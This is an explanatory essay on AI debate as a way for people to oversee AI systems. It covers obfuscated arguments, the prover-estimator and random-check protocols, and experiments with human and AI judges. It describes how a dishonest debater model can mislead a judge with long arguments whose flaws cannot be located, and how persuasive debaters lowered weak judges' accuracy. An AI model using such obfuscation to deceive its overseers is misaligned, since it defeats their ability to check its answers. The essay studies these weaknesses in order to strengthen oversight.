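A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work out alone. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for the number of primes below a million. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If those two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds only one number is left. The judge has to do some addition and test one number instead of a million. Irving and colleagues prove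 that, with perfect play and a suitable judge, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

### What an unanswered objection is worth

The judge learns almost nothing from the mere fact that Alice objected. The two systems are competing to win, so each will object whether or not the other is right. Similarly, if two critics each make fifty attempts to find an argument, both will nearly always succeed.

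In an AI debate, the judge is supposed to learn much more from whether an objection survives the best reply than from its mere existence. Irving and colleagues tried this kind of debate informally with people. Two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see, and each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that a pixel is green because it is part of the cat's eye. If it isn't green, the other debater, Bob, can win by revealing it, so by leaving it hidden he in effect admits that it is green. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game when the debaters knew how to play.

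An unanswered objection is stronger evidence that the objection is sound when the opponent is capable. In an invented example, a judge starts out 50 per cent sure that Alice's objection is sound. If it is sound, there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob will have no convincing reply. If it is unsound, the chance is only 5 per cent if Bob is capable. The likelihood ratio is then 18 to 1, so if Bob has no convincing reply, the judge should be about 95 per cent sure that the objection is sound. But if Bob is so weak that he would fail to answer 80 per cent of unsound objections, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1, and the judge should be only 53 per cent sure.

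The judge can also be the weak point. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already agree with the conclusion. If a prejudiced judge dismisses half of the replies that would otherwise have convinced them, the ratio drops from 18 to 1.8.

An unanswered objection is strong evidence only if a capable opponent would have found any flaw in it and the judge would have recognised the flaw. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, similarly said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if we assume the other debater raised all the relevant criticisms.

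Irving and colleagues try to make sure of this by matching the debaters in strength, for example by using two copies of the same model. Bob should then be able to expose any flaw that Alice knows about. But this doesn't help if Alice's argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. The proof about PSPACE avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

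### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters ran into this difficulty. People who knew physics debated problems in front of judges who did not. One question was what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online and accepted those who answered five critical reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

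The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest tactics. In a debate about an iceberg, for instance, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one place and only the ice in another. New rules dealt with this and several other tricks, but not with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, even when both know that its conclusion is wrong. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it.

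Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take more computing power than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that dishonest people could often put honest ones in this position using ordinary language.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written and reviewed a number of such arguments, but nobody had systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Barnes later thought it plausible that the honest debaters had used the wrong tactics, and could have made sturdier arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But AI systems may be better than people at producing obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem emerged naturally in the 2020 experiments,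 and takes this as a sign that debaters in some settings are likely to drift into obfuscation.

### The RSA-2048 illustration

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that 2048-bit RSA keys were still secure. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. RSA-2048 may therefore be factored eventually, but the illustration would work equally well with any number that neither debater can factor.

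The debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, because a standard test shows it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so there is none at all.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X could factor it by repeatedly halving the range, and would reach the smaller factor after about a thousand answers.

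The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that it must contain a mistake but that they don't know where. If the judge asks for more detail, each argument breaks up into smaller claims, and both debaters can repeat the complaint about each other's claims.

Barnes and Christiano think this example is too easy, because the two arguments look so different. Finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring the number, and the honest debater might be able to explain this to the judge. Suppose a capable opponent would find a mistake in a faulty proof 95 per cent of the time, but would almost never find the factors. The opponent's failure to find a mistake then supports the proof by 20 to 1, while the failure to find the factors hardly supports the dishonest argument. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments that nobody can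 refute without factoring a huge number.

The physics arguments gave the judge no such clue. Barnes and Christiano believed that, for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could give an obfuscated argument that looked just like an honest one. They also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted faulty proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

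### What the judge sees

A judge who faces a long argument that nobody can refute may be in either of two situations:

| | The argument is sound | The argument is obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| What its defender says | A flaw is unlikely enough that the judge should trust the argument | The same |
| What the opponent says | There is probably a flaw somewhere, but nobody can say where | The same |
| Who is being honest | The defender | The opponent |
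| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

The judge can't observe who is being honest, and everything else in the table is the same or nearly the same in both cases. An honest defender of a sound argument could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But that claim may be false, the defender may not know whether it's true, or they may know it only from long experience that they can't convey in a debate.

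Checking a few steps at random helps little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are correct and that exactly one is false. If one is false, a random sample of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of including it. If all 20 are correct, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.98, and the judge's confidence in the argument rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

| Steps checked, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding a single false step | Confidence if every checked step is correct |
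|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 950 | 95% | 95.2% |

A judge who can check 950 steps has little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that with those resources, both debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model imitating a human judge could look for flaws in every step. A judge who can check only 20 steps should stay close to their original opinion, like a reader who finds sound and unsound arguments almost equally convincing.

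### Features that might give an obfuscated argument away

A judge who distrusts all long arguments will distrust some honest ones, because honest arguments also become long when the audience doesn't know the subject. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 steps before it was half complete.

Dependence on every step is also an unreliable warning sign, because a mistake in any one of many steps could have undermined the honest arguments too. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Even a judge who was 99 per cent sure of each of 60 independent steps should think there is only a 55 per cent chance that all are correct.

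Some newer debate protocols have a rule against such fragile arguments, but honest debaters then lose whenever a fragile argument is the only kind they can give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. The rule is reasonable if accepting a false conclusion would be worse than missing a true one, but it means that a debater's defeat is not good evidence that its answer was wrong.

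The judge could also ask whether the debater reached its view in the way the argument suggests. A dishonest debater didn't, and an honest one may not have either. A physicist may see the answer at once by using a shortcut that a layperson has no reason to trust, and then have to construct a much longer argument without it. Experts may also be unable to describe what they are responding to, like the listener who recognised Gielgud's voice.

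For the same reason, an honest debater who finds an argument suspicious may be unable to explain why. Barnes's example, in the interview with Filan, was an argument about mechanics that seems fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler. A physicist might notice this after solving many such problems, but would find it hard to prove to the judge. A lay judge of mechanics is in much the same position as Barnes would have been in quantum physics, with no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

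One commenter on the 2020 experiments suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion might be just as hard to justify in the new debate. Those reasons would rest on patterns learned from many examples, which debate is poorly suited to checking.

### Which arguments a judge can trust

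Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search could find a flaw in it. A random search can do this if the argument is short enough for it to find a single flaw, or if the conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion of the 1,000-step argument could be false only if at least 100 steps were false. If the conclusion were false, checking 20 steps at random would find a false step at least 88 per cent of the time. Finding none would therefore raise the judge's confidence in the conclusion from 50 per cent to at least 89 per cent.

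*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who will accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds of them meet both conditions. If no more than half do, at least a quarter of the papers she is counting on must be wrong or unsupportive. If Bob checks ten of these at random, he will find a bad one about 94 per cent of the time. But if Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper is enough to overturn her majority, and ten random checks would find it only 20 per cent of the time.

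Li and colleagues also prove that fragile arguments need more checking under any protocol that can draw on people's judgements but not on information about how they reach them. Choosing which steps to check more cleverly would therefore not solve the problem without further knowledge of how people judge.

Debate may still let people verify arguments too long for anyone to follow unaided. But Barnes and Christiano think that these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters, and that people can't justify many important decisions with arguments that are short or robust enough. An expert may be right to be 90 per cent confident of something but unable, in a reasonable time, to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step. For such decisions, Barnes and Christiano think researchers could look for a restricted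 class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it by debate each time.

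## Debate rules that make a failed search for flaws informative

If Bob looks for a flaw in Alice's argument and finds none, the judge should trust the argument more only if Bob would probably have found a flaw had there been one. So far the judge has had to guess how likely that is. Since 2020, researchers have looked for debate rules that guarantee Bob would probably find a flaw if one existed, at least for some kinds of argument.

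### The 2020 rules

Barnes and Christiano wrote rules to stop a dishonest debater from escaping once the opponent has found a flaw. One of these rules, cross-examination, deals with words that change meaning halfway through an argument, as "the iceberg" did. Whenever Alice makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of her. Bob can later ask the copy what she meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate moved to next. If Alice settled on a meaning in advance, Bob can attack the step that fails under that meaning. If she didn't, the copy may contradict her, and Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

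Another rule requires a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose which part of the argument to discuss next. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. The debate ends when neither debater is willing to give up points to choose. This ending is slightly informative, because a debater who knew of a flaw would have a reason to give up points to discuss it.

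These rules help Bob expose a flaw only if he can locate it, so they don't help with obfuscated arguments, in which he knows there is a flaw but not where it is.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one AI, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. A second AI, Bob, reads all of it and names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Alice wins if it is correct. Bob will find a wrong step if there is one, provided he can predict what a person would say about each step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The plan is to trust Alice's answers after training, without asking a person, as long as Bob points to no flaw.

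The 2023 rules also allow for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because its method is flawed, and predicts that 75 per cent of people would agree that it is flawed. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge the study, and she wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 per cent.

The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with how much small errors in the judgements can change the probability of the conclusion. If an error of one percentage point in every judgement can move that probability by at most K points, the number of ratings grows with K². Even when K is 1, the figures in the published protocol would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so a practical version would need much better figures.

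The main limitation is that Alice has to write everything down. If she had written a large computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of it works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the 2023 results, points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short even when a version of that reasoning that a person could check is far too long to produce.

Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 simpler steps to justify to a person. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice could write only 2,000 by giving her own 1,000 and expanding just the one Bob picks. But then Bob has to know which of her 1,000 steps is wrong, and Alice can obfuscate again.

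The essay considers letting Bob test whether Alice can judge the steps she vouches for. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in various ranges, Bob can multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can show that she can't find them. This is the same idea as testing a searcher on questions where good arguments are known to exist. The method requires test problems that look just like the real ones, and for some puzzles Bob can't make any. The researchers could not define the required similarity and turned to a different protocol.

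### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
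3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier estimate with what his new probabilities imply about the claim. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the gap and Bob loses them. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points to him.
5. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
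6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the score depends on how far Bob's estimate was from that judgement.

The points at stake grow each round, so Bob loses more when his lie comes out than he gained by telling it.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1 points, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and she could do better only by knowing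 more than Bob about where the flaw is.

But suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim, yet he is off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim and loses just 0.1 points. If Alice's argument has this form in three successive rounds, his error on the claim that the person finally judges can be as small as 0.1 percentage points.

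The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities cause an error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion's probability. If the conclusion requires all of ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If it requires only a majority and two-thirds are true, ρ is 4, so Bob would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim to reverse the conclusion.

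Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, is guaranteed a certain average score against any opponent. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who can keep her average score below that level, using not much more computing power than she does. The second result does not require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose the debate but cannot help a dishonest one.

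The second result shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The computation he needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is already about a billion, so Alice has to divide her claims into very few parts.

The original proof also defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

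### A random check with a known chance of success

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit on how fragile an argument may be.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from these answers to her claim, she loses.
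3. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If it is over the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
5. After an agreed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgement.

Take the judge who will accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 are and do. If her conclusion is false, the true number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has a 17 in 66 chance, or 26 per cent, of choosing a bad one. For any number of papers, a false claim of two-thirds must be wrong about at least a sixth of them all, which gives Bob a chance of at least

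(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the fatal error. He can then object that the argument is too fragile. If the limit is 4, Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers are sound.

### Measuring fragility

Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is decisive if the conclusion would change when Alice is wrong about exactly those subclaims. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every decisive set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that meets this requirement.

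With 66 supporting papers out of 99, every decisive set includes at least 17 supporting papers, so it is enough to give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With only 50 supporting papers, each is decisive by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form a decisive set, so

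chance that Bob picks one of them = (their total weight) / ρ ≥ 1/ρ

The weights can differ. Suppose a conclusion requires one key measurement to be right and at least five of nine supporting studies to be sound, and Alice says that all ten subclaims are true. The measurement gets a weight of 1 and each study gets 1/5, for a total of 2.8. Bob should check the measurement 36 per cent of the time and each study 7 per cent of the time. If he gave all ten the same chance, he would check the measurement only 10 per cent of the time, even though an error there would be enough to defeat the conclusion.

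These chances multiply over several rounds. If ρ is at most 4 in each of three rounds, a false answer leads Bob to a false final claim in at least one of every 64 (4³) debates on average. Searching the entire argument, with 99 subclaims at each level, would require checking 99³ final claims.

| Form of every step | ρ | Debates needed on average to expose a false answer, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
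| A majority of 99 must be true, and Alice says 66 are | about 4 | at most 64 |
| A majority of 99 must be true, and Alice says 50 are | 50 | up to 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | up to 970,299 |

If Alice is honest, knows the answers and has a robust argument, she never loses. A judge who starts out 50 per cent sure of Alice's answer should therefore be only 50.4 per cent sure after she wins one debate of the first kind, but 73 per cent sure after 64 wins in a row and 96 per cent sure after 200. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every step, the judge would still be almost exactly 50 per cent sure after 200 wins.

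This arithmetic assumes the judge makes no mistakes about the final claims. A judge who wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would have an 87 per cent chance of rejecting an honest Alice at least once in 200 debates. The judge would then need to count how many debates Alice lost, because a single loss would no longer show that she was wrong.

### What Bob needs to know

In an ordinary debate, how strongly Bob's silence counts as evidence depends on his ability, which the judge has to estimate. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the judge can calculate the strength of that evidence from the form of the argument. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false or even suspect any of them. An ordinary computer program could do the rest of his job.

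This also answers a worry about prover-estimator debate. In an online discussion, a commenter asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or thoughts, and that a much stronger Alice could steer her arguments in ways Bob couldn't defend against. Alice can't exploit Bob's random choice, because his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ whatever she knows.

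The three protocols compare as follows:

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes out | The whole argument | One branch of it | One branch of it |
| What Bob does | Names a wrong step | Estimates probabilities | Measures fragility, then picks at random |
| Where the guarantee holds | On every question | On average over many questions | On every question |
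| When honesty is the best strategy | Whatever the opponent does | For Alice, if Bob adapts to her strategy | Whatever the opponent does |
| Arguments it can handle | Those short enough to write out in full | Stable ones | Stable ones |

An average-case guarantee is useful for training, because a system that is rewarded more for being right will tend to learn to be right. It is much less useful for judging whether one particular answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that they do not prove the judge can always tell which debater is correct. Li and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee, which holds for each question separately, though the judge may need many debates to benefit from it.

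The protocols also differ in the kind of equilibrium they reach. Prover-estimator debate reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Bob's best reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In the other protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues, who designed it, expect this to make training more stable.

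### Why cleverer rules would not help much

Li and colleagues' proof that choosing steps more cleverly would not rescue fragile arguments also gives a minimum number of questions to ask. Suppose a checker sees the whole structure of an argument and can ask a person about any of the final claims, but can use nothing else about human judgement. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are d rounds and the final claims are all different, then a checker that is wrong with probability at most δ, whether or not the conclusion is true, needs at least

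(1 − 2δ) × ρ^d

questions. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and 90 per cent reliability, that is 52 questions. Li and colleagues' own protocol would need about 147 debates, with one question at the end of each.

The proof starts from a case where the conclusion is true. When a checker asks too few questions, there is some set of final claims that it probably won't ask about but that would together overturn the conclusion. If the answers to exactly those claims were different, the conclusion would be false, but the checker would usually get the same replies, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart.

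The most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so people and programs can question it but can't look inside it. Mathematicians have much stronger methods for checking computations when they know exactly how each step works. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods could be adapted to human judgement, because someone would essentially have to read the code that implements it.

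*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses no second debater. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's methods work if errors in a small fraction of the judgements behind a conclusion would not change it, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, with equal weights. The second could avoid the lower bound, but it is hard to see why human judgements would follow such a pattern.

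Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could make more use of Bob. He may be as capable as Alice, but in their protocol he never uses what he knows about the subject.

### How many real arguments are robust?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) left open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes called the technical work impressive but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also thought the title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", was a bit misleading. Irving agreed with the comment, but the 2026 revision has the same title.

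Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why the result should not count for more, since it showed that Bob can withstand an obfuscated argument. Barnes answered that the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, because a judge can always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same class of arguments, so the objection applies to it too.

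When asked what kind of claim might have no stable argument, Barnes said that the rules exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes also gave Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translation. The model may translate a sentence correctly without having a compact and robust argument for its translation.

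Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of imprecise evidence. That could cover much empirical science. It is less clear how to handle laws and contracts, the motivating example in the 2023 paper. Lean can't settle what a clause means, because that is a matter of human judgement, yet one bad clause can ruin the document. According to the 2023 paper, misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions.

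Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the truth, though the revised paper no longer includes the proof. Even if the result holds, a judge would need reason to think the evidence is independent. In the example of the 99 papers, Bob's check works just as well if many of them share a mistake, because his chance of success depends only on how many are bad. But the check settles the question only if people are right to accept that a majority of sound papers is enough.

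Another commenter asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for example towards claims that sound positive. Irving called this a big issue, because a bias could make the conclusion wrong even if people checked every step, in which case choosing different steps to check wouldn't help. Irving was particularly worried about bias in judging AI safety research, because people tend to be too hopeful about any new safety scheme, and many organisations plan to have AI systems do this research and to oversee them with methods like debate.

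Another approach Barnes described is to find rules that separate out the arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was. They would know this for the proof that RSA-2048 isn't prime, but not for the claims about where its factors lie. If Bob then pointed out no flaw in a proof like the first, his silence would be strong evidence that it was sound, even though a single bad step would invalidate it.

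Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a correct proof that isn't in the book, so the honest debater can't win by finding mistakes and has to argue about which proof is clearer or more natural for a textbook. Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

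## What experiments with debate judges have found

Debate can work only if judges usually reach the right verdict. Researchers have tested whether they do by having people and AI models judge debates about questions with known answers.

### Early experiments with a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the first experiments, which used hard questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer such questions. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer that has an even chance of being right. As Michael explains in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that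 the judge could not see, and they could show the judge certified quotations from it.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters could also help judges who had not seen the text, especially when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on these tasks.

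When judges can't read the story, a verified quotation from it gives them a new fact. The early successes are therefore good evidence that debaters can pass on missing facts, but weaker evidence that they help judges evaluate reasoning. The same applies to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which also used questions about a text. It was the first work to raise judges' accuracy by training the debaters.

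### Human judges with prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words.

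The 507 human judges took part online in one of five conditions. Before reading anything, they said whether they believed a general claim, such as "supersonic aircraft exist." They also chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Roughly half started with the correct general belief.

In the basic debate condition, 92 people read one debate and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028), because 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, 16 of 80 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than after debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

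These results favour debate, but not decisively. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with so few people the final difference could be due to chance. The largest gain was among people with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, still less than half. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58 per cent right, which was not significantly better than guessing.

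Combining several people's verdicts helped more than having them talk. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote of their separate answers. The groups' accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it, or from 46 to 65 per cent with votes weighted by confidence. Other participants discussed the debate in a chat room, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63 per cent before the discussion to 62 per cent after it.

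### What a change of mind was worth

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61 to 60 per cent across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 5 for sceptics, which was not statistically significant.

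Both studies recorded which judges changed their answers, so we can calculate how strongly a switch indicates that the judge's first answer was wrong. The likelihood ratio in this table is the chance that a judge switched if their first answer was wrong, divided by the chance that they switched if it was right.

| | Switched, if wrong at first | Switched, if right at first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
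| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 3.3 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |

A change of mind after a debate favored the new answer by about 3 to 1, compared with at most 1.5 to 1 after consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, slightly more than half of the judges who switched after consultancy had initially been right, so on average they would have done better to keep their first answers. The ratios from Carro and colleagues are less certain because the debate figure depends on only four people who switched from right to wrong.

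In the COVID-19 study, consultants who argued against a judge's first answer changed the judge's mind 75 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 51 per cent of the time when the consultant was wrong. A judge who was 80 per cent confident in that first answer and then found the consultant convincing should therefore have dropped only to about 73 per cent.

Debate had a built-in advantage in these comparisons because its judges always heard a case for the right answer, while half of the consultancy judges heard only a case for the wrong one. The comparison is fair if the alternative to debate is an AI system that is wrong half the time and defends its answer regardless. Most systems are right more often than that, so debate faces a harder test against a consultant that chooses which answer to defend.

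### AI judges and panels

AI companies cannot pay people to judge every debate used in training, so the judge will often be another AI model. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. These are the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
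| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = .068). Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little and might still reduce it. Gemma, a small model, scored below chance after reading arguments from a much stronger model.

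To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 60 per cent and of GPT-4o from 54 to 61 per cent, but did not significantly change the accuracy of the others. Conflicting instructions may have affected these models' answers, since the researchers told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

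The researchers then put such models on panels of three or seven, with one belief in the majority by a single judge, and had them discuss each debate. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, wrong judges in the minority held out more often than right ones:

| Panel | Right minority judges who gave in | Wrong minority judges who gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
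| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This pattern reversed when the judges were a mixture of models with different assigned personalities. Among copies, it was not significant once the researchers allowed for how confident the judges were (p = .22). The pattern might still mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than truths, which would be bad for debate, but the copies may have held on more firmly to the false belief for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

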